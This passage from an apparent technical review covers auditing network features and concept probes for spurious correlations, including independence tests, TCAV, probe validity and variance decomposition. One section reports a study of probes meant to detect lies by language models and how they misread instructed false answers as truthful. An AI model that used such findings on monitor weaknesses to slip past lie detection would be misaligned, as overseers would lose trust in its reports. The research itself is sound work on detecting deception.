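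He and colleagues trace most false alarms in practice to errors in the regressions. If both regressions are slightly wrong over the same range of T, their residuals share a pattern that doesn't come from a real link between z and N. In one simulation, a kernel test, which can detect curved relations, gave false alarms in 21% of runs when it measured dependence along the same coordinate of the conditioning variable that the regressions used, and in 10% when it used a different coordinate.

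More test data make this problem worse if the regressions don't improve as well. Suppose regression errors create a correlation of 0.05 between the residuals. With 400 films, the test statistic is around √400 × 0.05 = 1, which is unremarkable. With 10,000 films, it is around 5, which looks like overwhelming evidence of dependence. Fitting the regressions on separate films doesn't solve this, because smooth errors from the two fits can still be correlated. In another simulation by He and colleagues, false alarms rose sharply in some settings with 200 training examples but stayed under control with 1,000.

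### Which variable to hold fixed

So far, the tests have held the diagnosis fixed. Whether this is right depends on what causes what. Veitch and colleagues start from their requirement that a prediction not change with the nuisance factor, which they call counterfactual invariance. Nobody observes the same film as it would have been on another scanner, so they work out which independence conditions an invariant prediction must satisfy in ordinary data:

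| What causes what | Source of the link between Y and N | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Any | f(X) ⟂ N given Y |
| The input causes the label | A common cause, without selection | f(X) ⟂ N |
| The input causes the label | Selection into the data, without a common cause | f(X) ⟂ N given Y |

The last row also requires that the part of the input that N affects have no useful information about the label of its own.

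Chest X-rays fit the first row if Y records the true diagnosis, because fluid causes the shadow on the film. A feature that depends only on the shadow is related to the scanner only through the disease, so holding the disease fixed removes the relation.

Conditioning on the label can be a mistake if the input causes the label. In the product-review example, suppose that helpfulness votes equal a review's quality plus its readers' generosity, which is unrelated to quality. The nuisance factor is the review's cheerfulness, which is correlated with generosity only because of book buyers. The output of a model that measures only quality is unrelated to cheerfulness, as it should be. But among reviews with the same number of votes, the better ones must have had less generous readers, so they tend to be less cheerful. If quality and generosity vary equally, and cheerfulness is generosity plus an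 equal amount of noise, the correlation between quality and cheerfulness at a fixed vote count is −0.58. A test that held the votes fixed would therefore wrongly flag the model as dependent on cheerfulness.

Veitch and colleagues tried both conditions as training penalties on a language model that classified Amazon reviews. In one dataset, the label was the review score, which causes the text, and they had altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a misleading signal. With the penalty that held the label fixed, switching that signal changed 1.4% of predictions. The best result with the other penalty was 2.8%, and strong versions of it reduced accuracy. On unaltered reviews where the label caused the text, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment words than it was with no penalty.

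The table does not settle every case. Many chest X-ray labels come from radiologists' reports, so the film arguably causes the label, which would make the second row apply. But that row's requirement, f(X) ⟂ N, would flag a perfect fluid detector whenever patients with fluid tend to go to one scanner. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume no such link between the nuisance factor and the part of the input it doesn't affect. When there is such a link, the auditor should still hold the true disease status fixed, if it is available.

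Passing the right test does not prove invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions limits how often a prediction would change with the nuisance factor. Suppose a feature is +1 for half the patients and −1 for the rest on one scanner, and the other scanner reverses the sign for everyone. The feature has the same distribution on both scanners, yet it would change for every patient who switched. Only imaging the same patients on both scanners would reveal this. Such perfect cancellation is unlikely for a scanner that shifts the texture of every film in the same direction, so the result weakens the test less as a screening tool than as a proof of invariance.

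### False alarms from coarse or wrong labels

All of these tests hold fixed only what the dataset records, and the feature may track more than that. Suppose a feature measures a patient's fluid as 0 for none, 1 for a little and 2 for a lot, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The scanner has no direct effect on this measurement. The hospital sends its sicker patients to scanner A, so 80% of the effusions there are large, compared with 20% on scanner B. The label Y records only whether there is an effusion.

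Among patients labelled as having an effusion, the feature averages 1.8 on scanner A and 1.2 on scanner B, and it separates the scanners with an AUC of 0.75. With 100 such patients per scanner, this AUC is about six standard errors above 0.5, so the partial test will almost certainly flag the feature as confounded. That result would be a false positive, because the AUC would be 0.50 among patients with the same amount of fluid. More films would make the false positive even more likely.

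Finer categories reduce the problem but don't remove it. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* for three normally distributed variables that all depend on one another. If two of them are independent given the exact value of the third, they are dependent given any categorized version of it. Splitting severity into two equal groups leaves 36% of the original covariance between the other two variables, and splitting it into four leaves 14%.

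Sun and colleagues propose a test that uses the categories to estimate correlations between the underlying continuous variables. It reduces each categorised variable to high or low, which discards information. The test in their later paper, *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2025), uses all the categories and therefore needs fewer examples. Both tests assume that the underlying variables are normally distributed, up to a change of scale. This assumption may suit a graded measure of severity, but it is less plausible for fluid, since most patients have none.

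Wrong labels have a similar effect. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random in the earlier example of the pure target feature at r = 0.8. Among films labelled "no effusion", half of those from the scanner with mostly effusion films actually show an effusion, compared with about 1% of those from the other scanner. The feature's AUC for the scanner at a fixed label rises from 0.50 to 0.74, although the feature doesn't respond to the scanner and the label errors are unrelated to the scanner. This is a serious concern for X-ray collections with software-generated labels.

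The auditor can compare the feature across scanners in patients who certainly have no fluid, because severity can't vary among them. A feature that responds to the scanner in everyone will still differ between scanners in this group, while a pure severity feature will not. This test misses features that respond to the scanner only when fluid is present. To detect those, the auditor needs a radiologist to grade the amount of fluid on some of the effusion films, and can then compare scanners within each grade.

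## Whether a probe or concept vector measures its concept

An independence test starts from a feature and shows what it responds to. Auditors can also start from a concept, such as fluid or scanner type, and look for a direction in the activations that represents it. The resulting probe or concept activation vector (CAV) is labeled with that concept from the start, so any judgment that it is legitimate or spurious depends on whether the label is correct.

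### How TCAV works

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures how a network's output changes when its activations move towards a concept.

To test whether an effusion classifier responds to a scanner, an auditor collects films from that scanner as concept examples, plus a random set of other films. The auditor then fits a concept activation vector (CAV), v, to one layer's activations on the two sets. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and points towards the concept examples.

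The auditor next takes films that show an effusion and calculates a directional derivative for each film x:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations, and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for effusion. S(x) is the rate at which that score rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the fraction of these films for which S(x) is positive. A TCAV score near 1 means that moving the activations towards the scanner nearly always raises the effusion score, and one near 0 means that it almost never does. A TCAV score near 0.5 means that the move has no consistent effect.

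Any two sets of films produce a CAV, even if both are random, so the auditor has to rule out chance. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues repeat the procedure with a new random set each time, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores with those of vectors trained only on random images.

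Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues tested the method on networks whose reliance on images they could measure independently. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on the captioned pictures, varying how accurate the captions were. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each had relied on the image. All four recognised cabs mainly from the image, but their reliance on the image for cucumbers varied with the accuracy of the captions. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people shown saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction, correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time.

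This was a favourable test because the researchers could make clean examples of the concept. For captions, they used pictures in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption, so no cab or cucumber was left. An auditor can't make equally clean examples of a scanner's texture, because a scan that shows the texture also shows a patient.

### From a score to a verdict

A TCAV score measures how much a network relies on a direction, and the auditor has to judge whether that reliance is legitimate. A significant score for fluid suggests that the network uses a legitimate feature, while a significant score for scanner type, whether high or low, suggests that it uses a spurious one. If the score isn't significant, "undecided" is a safer verdict than "unused". For age, the verdict depends on what the auditor has decided about the task. TCAV can't show that a feature is mixed, because each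 vector is labeled with only one concept.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues studied a network that graded diabetic eye disease and found a fairly high score for aneurysms among mild cases, although doctors associate them with a more severe grade. The network also tended to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted wanted the network to give aneurysms less weight in mild cases, a medical judgement that could not have been made from the score alone.

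The score uses only the sign of each derivative. If, on every film, moving towards fluid raises the output by 2 and moving towards the scanner raises it by 0.01, both concepts score 1. The score is even less informative in the second-to-last layer of DenseNet-121. The output is a weighted sum of that layer's neurons, so the derivative along any single vector is the same for every film, and the vector's score must be exactly 0 or 1.

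The significance test doesn't measure the size of the effect either. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of 0.0045, so even an average of 0.52 is highly significant. All 500 runs also use the same concept examples, so repeating them cannot reveal a flaw in those examples.

For concepts with little influence, scores can change from one analysis to the next. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the vector becomes more stable as the auditor adds random examples, but that the score may not. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, explain this with a simple model. Suppose the estimated derivative for one film is normally distributed around its true value μ, with standard deviation τ. Then

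P(S > 0) = Φ(μ/τ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. More data makes τ smaller, but if μ is zero, the probability stays at one half, so the film's vote remains a coin flip.

Schnoor and colleagues replace the vote with Φ(S/τ), which they interpret as the probability that the true derivative is positive. An estimate half a standard deviation above zero then counts as 0.69 instead of 1, so the vote reflects the strength of the evidence. The result is still not fully reproducible. For an exactly neutral concept, the new vote is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its variance is a third of the old vote's, and more data doesn't reduce it further.

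The choice of layer can also reverse the result of a test. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes and tested whether crosses affected one of its classes. The test found a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the vectors detected crosses with over 93% accuracy in every layer. Results from different layers disagreed completely for only 5.5% of the concept-class pairs on these images and 2.1% on photographs, but they disagreed substantially for 23% and 14% respectively. An auditor who tests only one layer therefore runs a real risk of reaching a conclusion that tests on other layers would not support.

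### When a concept vector is itself mixed

If the concept examples differ from the random ones in more than the concept, the vector will represent the other differences too. Suppose a layer has one neuron for fluid and one for the scanner, and the network's output uses only the fluid neuron. An auditor collects films from the scanner, 30% of which show an effusion, and films from other machines, 10% of which do. A common way to compute a CAV is to subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. This gives

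v = (0.2, 1)

up to its length. The derivative has the same sign as 0.2, so it is positive on every film. The TCAV score is 1, and with large enough sets it is 1 in every run. The auditor concludes that the network relies on the scanner, which it ignores completely. If both sets had the same share of effusions, v would be (0, 1) and the derivative would be 0.

Nicolson and colleagues produced a similar error in a trained network. In one version of their artificial dataset, triangles were the only red shapes, and the network had to recognise striped triangles of any colour. Red got a high TCAV score, but not when colour and shape were unrelated. Because the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used red. They attribute the score to the similarity between the vectors for red and for triangles. However,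 perfect accuracy doesn't rule out that the network used red, because a small contribution from red need not cause errors.

Nicolson and colleagues then audited a melanoma classifier for three possible nuisance factors in skin photographs (rulers, dark corners and dark borders). They built the concept vectors by comparing 70 images of each concept with 30 sets of random images. The vectors detected the nuisance factors with 80% to 90% accuracy, but vectors for medical concepts, such as irregular blood vessels, reached only 50% to 65%. Replacing the random images with images that lacked the medical concept raised the accuracy of the medical vectors to 60% to 75%, but also changed what they represented. The vector for regular blood vessels became more similar to the one for irregular vessels than to any other, probably because both came from comparisons with the same images. Nicolson and colleagues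 decided that neither set of medical vectors could support a conclusion.

The result for rulers was no clearer. The ruler vector from one layer had a positive influence on the melanoma score and the vector from another layer had a negative influence, though their accuracies differed by less than a percentage point. The right verdict for the ruler is therefore "undecided", even though the network clearly encodes it.

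### Vectors trained without their concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested whether a probe's accuracy is evidence that it has found the intended concept, as many researchers assume. They trained probes on images that did not contain the concept, using 148 kinds of object and ResNet-50, a standard image network.

For horses, they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then ran it on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly identified as containing one, such as empty pastures. They trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without horses. On new images with and without horses, the second probe did almost as well as the first. Across all 148 concepts, probes trained on false positives averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

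The two vectors were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction, 0 at right angles). The vectors for sinks and toilets, two objects that appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

The accuracy result is strong evidence that a probe can succeed without measuring its concept. The similarity between the two vectors is weaker evidence about what ordinary probes learn, because the researchers chose the false positives for their high scores on the first vector. A second vector trained on them would point in a similar direction whatever had caused the errors. The ordinary vectors did capture something about their concepts. Moving activations along the vector for dogs raised the probability of a dog breed about 70% of the time, and the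 probability of most other classes about half the time. This fits a vector that mixes the concept with its usual surroundings.

They propose three measures of how well a vector matches its concept:

- **Hard accuracy** is the accuracy after replacing each image's background with a random one, so that the surroundings no longer help.
- **The segmentation score** is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline.
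- **Augmentation robustness** measures how little the vector's reading changes when an edit leaves the concept in place, such as flipping the image. If the edit changes the activations by Δz, it is the average of 1 − |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖.

They compared several ways of training vectors, each with 50 examples of the concept:

| Training method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
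|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Difference of averages | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Matching the object's outline | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Classifier, same weights everywhere in the image | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Matching the outline, same weights everywhere | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance without the usual backgrounds. Training vectors to match the object's outline reduced ordinary accuracy but improved every other measure, so an auditor who chose the most accurate vector would have rejected the better-aligned ones. Some of the drop in hard accuracy may come from the network, which might not reliably recognise a horse pasted into a kitchen. A robustness of 0.94 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a random direction in a layer with 10,000 dimensions is nearly at right angles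 to any change and would score about 0.99.

For chest X-rays, a radiologist could outline the fluid and check how much of a fluid vector's evidence comes from inside the outline. A good segmentation score would not rule out that the vector responds to scanner texture, because the texture covers the whole film, including the outlined area.

### Equal accuracy, different measurements

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof that accuracy cannot show whether a probe measures only its target. Let T and N each be 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

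s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

Every example with T = 1 gets an s₂ of at least 1, and every example with T = 0 gets at most α, which is below 1. Both scores therefore rank every positive example above every negative one and have an AUC of 1, but only s₂ changes with the nuisance factor.

When the scores are noisy, the mixed score can predict T better than the pure one, because N also helps to predict T. For example, if α is 0.6, N matches T on 90% of examples, and both scores have added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the AUC for T is 0.991 for the pure score and 0.997 for the mixed one. An auditor who chose the probe with the higher AUC would therefore choose the mixed one.

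What accuracy leaves out is discriminant validity, a standard that psychologists apply to tests of personality and ability. Measures of two related traits may correlate, but a measure of one should not depend on the other once the first is fixed. For a probe, this is the condition of independence from N at fixed T. Klein also measures it directly by editing the input so that only N changes:

nuisance sensitivity = average change in score when N changes / average difference in score between T = 1 and T = 0

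The average in the denominator comes from data where T and N are unrelated. For s₂, the sensitivity is α. For a feature z = aT + bN + noise, it is b/a, so it doesn't depend on the feature's scale. A value of 1 means changing the nuisance factor shifts the score as much as changing the target does.

Klein tested two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in four settings:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance factor | How the edits change the nuisance factor |
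|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | People rewrote the comments on food |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | A language model swapped names, pronouns and gendered nouns |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | A language model rephrased, for example, "doesn't work" as "fails" |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | A language model added or removed words like "I" |

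Editing a text might change its score even when the edit changes neither the target nor the nuisance factor. To measure this effect, Klein made placebo edits that changed neither factor and only swapped neutral words for synonyms. These edits typically moved the score by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the difference between the target classes. The comparison is less exact for the restaurant reviews, because the human rewrites were larger than the placebo edits.

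In each setting, Klein trained 70 standard linear probes with different layers, methods and settings on three samples of data where the nuisance factor matched the target 90% of the time. Klein then used an equivalence test to find the probes that were as accurate as the best one, because a small test set can hide a difference in accuracy. The test counts a probe as equal to the best only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference in AUC lies entirely within ±0.01. Klein chose the best probe on the same test data, so the ranges below describe these probes and are not a formal test.

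| Setting | Best AUC (Qwen, Gemma) | Sensitivity of equally accurate probes, Qwen | Sensitivity of equally accurate probes, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Opinion and negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Opinion and first person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

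Changing only the comments on food moved the score of the most sensitive service probe in the table by 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Equally accurate occupation probes differed more than fourfold in how much they responded to gender. More accurate probes were not reliably more or less sensitive, since the rank correlation between AUC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

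Checking that a probe responds to its target also fails to show whether it responds to other concepts. When people rewrote the comments on service, every probe close to the best moved by 0.84 to 1.19 times the difference between classes, as a good service probe should, but the same probes' sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

### What makes a probe sensitive

Most of the sensitivity came from the correlation between the target and the nuisance factor in the probe's training data. When Klein trained probes on data without that correlation, the average shift for the best probes stayed within ±0.08 for the biographies and both sets of Amazon edits. For restaurant reviews on Qwen, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28.

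The two Amazon settings show that a correlation in ordinary reviews matters less than one in the probe's training examples. Negation naturally goes with negative opinions, appearing in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person wording appears about equally often in both. But after training with the same artificial correlation, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. An auditor therefore needs to judge a probe's risk from the examples that trained it, not from which nuisance factors usually accompany the concept.

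Some sensitivity to food remained because the models represent service and food along overlapping directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, so moving along one also moved along the other. Averages can hide this sensitivity. On Qwen, after training on reviews in which service and food were unrelated, the median probe's average shift was only 0.07, but individual reviews moved by 0.25 in one direction or the other.

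### Choosing a less sensitive probe

An auditor who can't edit inputs can still choose a better probe using examples labelled for both target and nuisance factor. Klein compared the usual rule, which picks the probe with the highest AUC, with two others:

- **Conflict rule:** pick the probe with the highest AUC for the target on examples where target and nuisance factor disagree, such as reviews that praise the service but criticise the food. In the noisy example above, the pure score gets 0.99 on such examples and the mixed one 0.83.
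- **Leakage rule:** among probes within 0.01 of the best AUC, pick the one whose score reveals least about the nuisance factor at a fixed target.

The table gives the average sensitivity of the chosen probe and, in brackets, the change in AUC for the target relative to the usual rule. The last column adds probes that first remove the nuisance factor's direction from the activations.

| Setting and model | Highest AUC | Conflict rule | Leakage rule | Conflict rule, with removal available |
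|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 (−0.012) | 0.50 (−0.013) | 0.34 (−0.007) |
| Service, Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 (−0.005) | 0.27 (−0.004) | 0.11 (−0.004) |
| Occupation, Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 (−0.001) | 0.09 (−0.004) | 0.03 (−0.002) |
| Occupation, Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 (−0.002) | 0.12 (−0.006) | 0.02 (−0.002) |
| Negation, Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 (0.000) | 0.07 (−0.007) | 0.00 (0.000) |
| Negation, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 (0.000) | 0.06 (−0.004) | 0.00 (−0.001) |
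| First person, Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.07 (−0.002) |
| First person, Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.002) | 0.08 (−0.007) | 0.04 (−0.003) |

The conflict rule reduced sensitivity wherever the usual choice was noticeably sensitive, with an average AUC loss of at most 0.012. The leakage rule slightly increased sensitivity for negation. Both rules can only choose among the probes they are given. The service probe on Qwen still had a sensitivity of 0.54 under the conflict rule, and 0.34 when removal was available.

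The conflict rule also needs enough examples where the target and the nuisance factor disagree. The Spanish X-ray collection has so few pneumothorax films from Imaging Dynamics machines that it would hardly support the rule.

### Limits of machine-judged edits

An edit to the nuisance factor is useful only if it leaves the target unchanged. Klein had two language models compare each edited text with its original, without labeling which was which, and kept an edit only if both models accepted it. Klein kept 93% of the gender edits, 68% of the first-person edits, 58% of the negation edits and 41% of the food edits.

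For restaurant reviews, Klein could compare these judgements with human labels. By those labels, 94% of the accepted edits were correct, compared with 83% of all the edits judged. But the two models rejected half of the correct edits, so the accepted ones may not be typical.

Klein also planted errors in edits that both models had accepted. At most 10% of reversed opinions, changed occupations and garbled texts passed both models. Changes in the strength of an opinion were harder to detect. One model alone accepted 58% to 68% of them, and up to 18% passed both. This matters most for negation, where replacing "one-of-a-kind" with "not ordinary" also weakens the praise. Two other language models rated 12% to 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits as wrong.

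These errors make the exact sensitivities uncertain, especially the small ones for negation. They are unlikely to explain the differences between probes, because every probe in a setting was tested on the same edits, and the ranking of probes was similar whichever model's judgements Klein used. For restaurant reviews, sensitivity did depend on the filter. On Qwen, it ranged from 0.61 to 1.15 with all the food edits and from 0.46 to 0.89 with only the accepted ones.

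For some nuisance factors, clean edits may rarely be possible. In a fourth dataset, of online comments, Klein replaced mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people with mentions of Christians or straight people. The two models accepted only 13% of these swaps, and often rejected the others because changing the group changed the claim. For example, a comment about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple means something different if the couple is straight.

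### Truth probes that track obedience

Probes meant to detect lies by language models have the same weakness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on examples in which a false answer followed an instruction and a true one broke it. One example compared "[11]" with "(13)" as answers to a request for 7 + 6 in square brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, eight of nine probes from earlier work had an AUC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually rated the false answer as more truthful. The ninth scored 0.96, but it got every comparison backwards on another of the paper's tests.

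von Klinski and colleagues largely fixed this with better training data. They trained a probe on simple true and false statements, then added questions that instructed the model to answer falsely, so that truth no longer correlated with obedience. The new probe scored 1.00 on the brackets test, compared with 0.11 for a similar probe trained without those questions. It also scored 0.98 at telling true answers from false ones when the model was told to play a character such as a flat-earther, up from 0.89.

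The perfect score is less surprising than the improvement on characters, because the researchers had designed the training data to remove that correlation. An earlier probe, which works by asking the model whether it has just lied, scored almost perfectly on the brackets test and two similar ones when used on a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. But its AUC on the characters' answers was 0.17, so some other nuisance factor, which the researchers have not identified, must have distorted its scores.

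## Dividing shared variance among correlated concepts

Auditors usually fit probes and concept vectors one concept at a time, so two correlated concepts can both get credit for the same variation in a layer. The alternative is to fit all the annotated concepts together and divide the variance of the layer's activations among them, but statisticians have not agreed on how to divide the variance that correlated concepts share.

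### Why the overlap has no unique owner

Let c₁ and c₂ be concepts with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Suppose a feature responds only to c₁:

z = c₁ + noise, where the noise has variance 1

The feature's variance is 2, and the two concepts together explain half of it (R² = 0.50). On its own, c₁ explains 0.50 and c₂ explains 0.8²/2 = 0.32. Removing c₂ from a regression on both concepts loses nothing. Removing c₁ loses only 0.18, because c₂ can stand in for most of it. The other 0.32 is variance that either concept could explain, and each rule treats it differently:

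| Rule | c₁ | c₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal R² (each concept alone) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Partial R² (loss when the concept is removed) | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Sequential, c₁ first | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sequential, c₂ first | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Shapley (average over all orders) | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| PMVD (weighted average over orders) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Marginal R² counts the overlap twice and partial R² leaves it out. The Shapley rule comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperated. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, note that much of the literature uses it, sometimes without the name, but that no unique method exists. For a feature β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + noise, the variance that it gives to c₁ is

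β₁² + β₁β₂ρ + ½(β₂² − β₁²)ρ²

where ρ is the correlation, as Grömping (2007) shows in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*. The last term moves variance from the stronger concept to the weaker one, which is why c₂ gets 0.16 without affecting the feature. PMVD (proportional marginal variance decomposition) avoids this by weighting the orders so that a concept with a coefficient of zero gets nothing. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, considers the Shapley rule better for explanation and PMVD better for prediction.

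With enough data, a regression would give coefficients of 1 and 0, but this doesn't settle how to divide the variance. Grömping points out that different causal structures can produce the same regression. Suppose c₁ is heart size and c₂ is age. Ageing can enlarge the heart, so age influences the feature, and giving it a share of zero would be misleading. If c₂ is instead a scanner that happens to receive the patients with enlarged hearts, its share should be zero, even though the regression is the same.

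Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, question whether the shares must add up to the total variance. If a feature is c₁ + c₂ without noise and the concepts have a correlation of −0.9, they nearly cancel, so the feature's variance is only 0.2 and each concept's share is 0.1. At another hospital, where the concepts are uncorrelated, the same feature would have a variance of 2. Zhu and Apley prefer to measure each variable by the variance of its own contribution, which is 1 for both concepts at both hospitals.

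Shapley shares also depend on how many similar concepts the auditor supplies. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) shows that if d variables are perfect copies, each gets 1/d of the variance they explain. An auditor who listed ten nearly identical scanner settings could therefore make each one look unimportant. An auditor who needs only a yes-or-no answer for each concept can avoid dividing the variance. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024), for example, tests whether a prediction depends on a concept once the other concepts are known.

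### How ICON divides a layer

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) applies variance decomposition to the layers of a trained network. ICON ("independent canonical concepts") requires the layer's activations and an audit set with annotated concepts, and it treats the outcome label as another concept.

1. Standardise every neuron and every concept to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find a weighted sum of neurons, h, and a weighted sum of concepts, c, whose covariance is as large as possible. This technique is called partial least squares.
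3. Subtract from the activations what h explains and from the concepts what c explains, then repeat step 2 on what remains. Stop when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance between neurons and concepts. The resulting neuron sums are uncorrelated, so their variances add up without overlap.
4. For each pair, rank the concepts by their squared weights in c. Add them to a regression for h in that order, and credit each concept with the extra variance it explains.
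5. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs and divide by the layer's total variance. Whatever is left is the unexplained share.

Step 4 assigns variance to one concept at a time, starting with the strongest, which gets all the variance it shares with weaker ones. For the feature z above, the weights are 0.78 for c₁ and 0.62 for c₂, so c₁ comes first. It gets 0.50, c₂ gets 0, and 0.50 remains unexplained, which matches how the feature was built.

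Because the data cannot determine which concept shared variance belongs to, Rane and colleagues present this ordering as a convention that reduces false alarms. Grömping is more critical of using the data to choose a single order, which she says can produce "quite arbitrary allocations".

### A simulation with known causes

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on artificial images of coloured shapes. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the image. The other 85 did not, but 60 of them had a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with one of the 15. The researchers trained 90 networks to predict a binary outcome and calculated each concept's true share of the variance in three layers. They then gave 500 images and 30 of the concepts to ICON and seven other methods: linear probes, two kinds of concept vector, marginal R², partial R², Shapley shares and regression coefficients.

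The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between estimated and true shares, after rescaling both sets to sum to 1. It ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1.

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

As the correlation between irrelevant and real concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12. With ICON, it grew by a factor of at most 1.2. Partial R² was also robust to correlation, but it assigned irrelevant concepts three to seven times as much importance as ICON did, even when they correlated with nothing.

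This suggests that partial R²'s error came mainly from small samples. With 500 images, an irrelevant concept explains about 0.2% of the variance by chance, which adds up over 30 concepts. Partial R² needed about 5,000 images to match ICON in the second-to-last layer, while ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images. ICON's advantage over partial R² may therefore come largely from discarding weak components in step 3, and less from how it divides the overlap. The advantage is still useful, since few hospitals have thousands of annotated films.

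The simulation's design also favoured the strongest-first rule. The 15 real causes were independent of one another, so ICON never had to divide variance between two correlated concepts that both affected the image. Each misleading concept correlated with only one real cause, so the real cause would normally be the stronger of the two.

### What the strongest-first rule can hide

To see what happens when both concepts matter, take two features from the earlier independence tests, with the same noise: the pure one (a = 1, b = 0), which ignores the scanner N, and the mixed one (a = 0.6, b = 0.4), which responds to both the scanner and the disease T. The table gives the share of each feature's variance that goes to the scanner:

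| Correlation of T and N in the audit set | Pure, strongest first | Pure, Shapley | Mixed, strongest first | Mixed, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 4% | 16% | 26% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 26% | 5% | 36% |
| 0.94 | 0% | 35% | 2% | 39% |

The strongest-first rule never produces a false alarm for the pure feature, while the Shapley rule gives the scanner up to 35%. But the strongest-first rule shrinks the scanner's share of the mixed feature from 16% to 2%, although the feature hasn't changed. At a correlation of 0.94, an auditor could easily dismiss the scanner as unimportant. Shapley shares wouldn't help much, since 35% and 39% are hard to tell apart.

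The rule is also unstable when two concepts are about equally strong. At a correlation of 0.80, it assigns the scanner 8% when a = 0.51 and b = 0.49, but 71% when the two coefficients are swapped. In a small audit set, chance could determine which concept goes first.

The rule can also produce false alarms. Suppose a feature is the sum of fluid, heart size and noise, which are unrelated and each have variance 1. Both conditions lengthen a patient's hospital stay, so length of stay correlates 0.6 with each. The feature correlates 0.69 with length of stay and 0.58 with each condition, so the rule takes length of stay first and assigns it 48% of the variance. But length of stay cannot have affected the film, which was taken earlier, and partial R² would correctly give it zero. An auditor should therefore report partial R² beside ICON's shares when the audit set is large enough, and treat strongly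 correlated concepts as a group.

### Skin-cancer networks with inserted artefacts

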